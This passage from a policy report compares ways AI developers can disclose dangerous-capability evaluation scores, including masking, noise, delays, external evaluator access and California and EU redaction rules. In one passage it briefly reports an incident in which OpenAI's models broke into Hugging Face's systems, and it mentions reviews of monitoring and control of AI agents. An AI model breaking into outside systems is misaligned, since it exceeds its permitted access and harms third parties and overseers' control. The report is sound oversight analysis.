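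The publisher could reduce the standard deviation to two points by averaging about 28 models instead of three. It could also raise ε to about 9.4, but some results could then be 12,000 times as likely under one score as under another, which is hardly any protection. Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because their ε values add up. A publisher that released a new noisy mean every quarter with ε at 1 would reach a total of 4 within a year.

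The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census and had the same trouble with small numbers. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, studied a trial of the method on 2010 data. For census blocks, the smallest areas, the noisy population counts were off by 39 people on average, while the median inhabited block had only 23 residents. The Bureau then adjusted the counts so that none were negative and those for small areas agreed with those for larger ones. This reduced the average error to about five people but introduced a slight bias, making counts too high for small blocks and too low for large ones.

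Limiting a noisy group mean to a fixed range would also cause bias. If the publisher replaced any noisy mean above 100 with 100 and any below 60 with 60, a group whose true mean is 95 would appear, on average, as about 91. Although the noise is unbiased, this correction would understate the strongest groups.

A publisher can safely announce how much noise it adds so that readers can allow for it, unlike the agencies that have to keep their disclosure rules secret. Readers still have to trust the publisher to draw the noise only once, because a developer that disliked the first result could quietly draw again. Swapping scores between named models would be worse, since it would mislead readers about which model was the strongest.

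Noise makes more sense for uplift trials, which have more records and anonymous participants. In a trial with 153 participants, the overall success rate would need noise with a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. This noise would protect the participants' privacy but wouldn't hide how much the model helped.

### Publishing the score and withholding the test

All of these methods hide numbers, but the test questions, elicitation methods and transcripts are more useful to an attacker. A developer can instead publish exact scores and keep that material private, which is broadly what the Frontier Model Forum's tiers recommend. Public averages, trends and maximums then stay exact, but readers may not be able to tell what the numbers mean. A score of 96% is alarming if the questions resemble the hard parts of making a weapon, but much less so if they come from a textbook.

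In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard meant to solve this for chemistry and biology benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. Under these criteria, a report should explain which threat each test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test and elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human experts scored, and how the results led to the overall conclusion. Assessors give each criterion full, half or no credit.

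STREAM requires reports to include the statistics that best represent the model's performance, along with their uncertainty. For full credit, reports must also give the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter even if the typical answer is harmless. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run.

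The standard lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. The report should include a sample question and answer for each test, but the developer may black out most of both. The sample in the paper hides the name of the pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps. It still shows what kind of task the model faced, roughly how long the hidden passages are, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

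A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test, since STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. The outside party's statement helps only if readers trust that party and know what it checked.

### What the 2025 model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the three reports it assessed came close to meeting the whole STREAM standard, though all three came out before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The paper's three authors had all helped to write STREAM, but they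 sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Safety might justify withholding some elicitation details. It is a weaker reason to omit sample questions, which developers can redact, and hardly a reason to omit the statement about evidence, which would barely help an attacker. Details are also often missing where there is no danger. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published AI test results of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

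An exact score can mislead without such details. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 appeared to be no improvement. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report said which version it had used, but not that this might hide a difference between the models.

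### Publishing later

A developer could also publish everything after a fixed delay. A delay is useful when the developer needs time to fix a problem, as when OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra's handling of DNA-screening requests before SecureBio published its results. Readers eventually get exact figures, and nobody has to design a mask.

Until then, the public table lacks its most important rows. With a delay of two quarters, a reader in quarter 10 would see scores for only the first eight invented models. The highest visible score would be 66%, and a straight line through the eight scores would predict about 76% for the newest model, which scored 96%. The same delay makes the table more outdated when models improve faster. A developer may replace its best model twice in six months, even though that may be a short delay for a vulnerability report.

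A publisher that delays results can limit the bias in public risk estimates by announcing how many results it is holding back and when they will appear. Readers then know that the table is incomplete and can notice if the publisher misses the date. A delay without a fixed date can easily become permanent.

### Showing everything to a few outsiders

Developers can give the full results to governments or independent evaluators and let them publish conclusions. The Census Bureau did much the same when it let approved economists use its internal income file.

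How much these outsiders can check depends on their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, with little information about the model. At the middle level, they get much more information and can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, they can examine the whole model, retrain it, and see comprehensive documentation.

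Better access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that simple questioning would miss, and makes them less likely to overstate a danger. But evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Giving evaluators access also creates risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one might carry technical knowledge from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where evaluators read documents on site. Despite these risks, the dangerous material reaches only a few people who have signed agreements, rather than the public.

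Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

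The paper sets out four levels of publicity for such work. The evaluators could publish nothing, announce only that a review had taken place, release a summary, or release a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning. A bare announcement may mislead readers, who could take it as a sign that all was well. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

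That last statement helps readers judge how much the redactions matter, which they can't do from the visible text alone. Readers can mostly ignore even half a page of redactions if the evaluators say it doesn't affect their conclusion, but if the evaluators say it does, readers know that the published evidence is incomplete, though perhaps not whether the missing part would raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

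Actual agreements have given developers more control. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face incident, apart from an agreed description of the scope and terms. Anthropic had similarly broad rights over METR's autumn assessment. In METR's report on four companies' control over their AI agents, the evaluators removed some supporting context without marking each removal. Some developers may refuse to take part unless they can block publication altogether, and the paper discusses an exit clause that would allow this as a possible compromise. If a developer used it, the public would learn only that a review had taken place and what it was for.

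### What the law lets developers redact

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

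These rules are helpful, but they might not cover top-coding. The law requires a summary of results, so a developer could report only a group mean and leave out the exact scores. The developer would then have redacted nothing, and would probably have no duty to explain the masking. A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could violate that ban by listing 80% as the newest model's own score without saying it was a group mean.

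The law requires less public disclosure about models that companies use internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. The law's redaction rules apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with it, so they wouldn't cover a report from an outside evaluator such as METR.

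The European Union distinguishes more sharply between what regulators see and what the public sees. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report with all test results relevant to understanding a model's serious risks, the testing and elicitation methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They can't redact any of this unless national security law requires it. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version.

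The Code entitles the public to much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary only if, and only as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary needs to give only high-level descriptions of the results. They can remove information to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the measure on public summaries doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed. A company could therefore give the AI Office exact scores and transcripts while publishing no numbers. Publishing a group mean would go beyond what the Code requires.

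The Code is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act without following the Code.

### The options compared

The table applies each option to the ten invented models as of quarter 10. In the first six rows, the publisher masks the three scores above 60% and reports the others exactly.

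| Option | What readers learn about the newest model (true score 96%) | Average of all the models (true value 46%) | What stays hidden | Whom readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top-coding | Above 60 | 40, if they take 60 as each hidden score | How far each score is above the cut-off | The publisher, to apply the cut-off consistently |
| Group mean | 80 on average for its group | 46 | Differences within the group | The publisher, to calculate the mean correctly |
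| Score bands | Between 90 and 100 | 46.5, using midpoints | The exact score within each band | The publisher, to set the bands before testing |
| Counts at 60, 70 and 90 | One unnamed model reached 90 | Between 44 and 48 | Names and exact scores | The publisher, to set the thresholds before testing |
| Group mean and variance | Between 89 and 97, if it is the strongest | 46 | Very little in a small group | The publisher, to calculate both correctly |
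| Group mean with noise (ε = 1) | About 80 for its group, give or take 19 | About 46, give or take 6 | Almost everything about a small group | The publisher, to draw the noise only once |
| Exact scores, private test content | 96 | 46 | Questions, elicitation details and transcripts | The test's designers, or an outsider who has seen the content |
| Delay of two quarters | Nothing until quarter 12 | 36, from the first eight models | The newest results, for a time | The publisher, to keep to the date |
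| Full access for outside evaluators | The evaluators' conclusion | Only if the evaluators can publish it | Whatever the developer can redact | The evaluators, and the terms they accepted |
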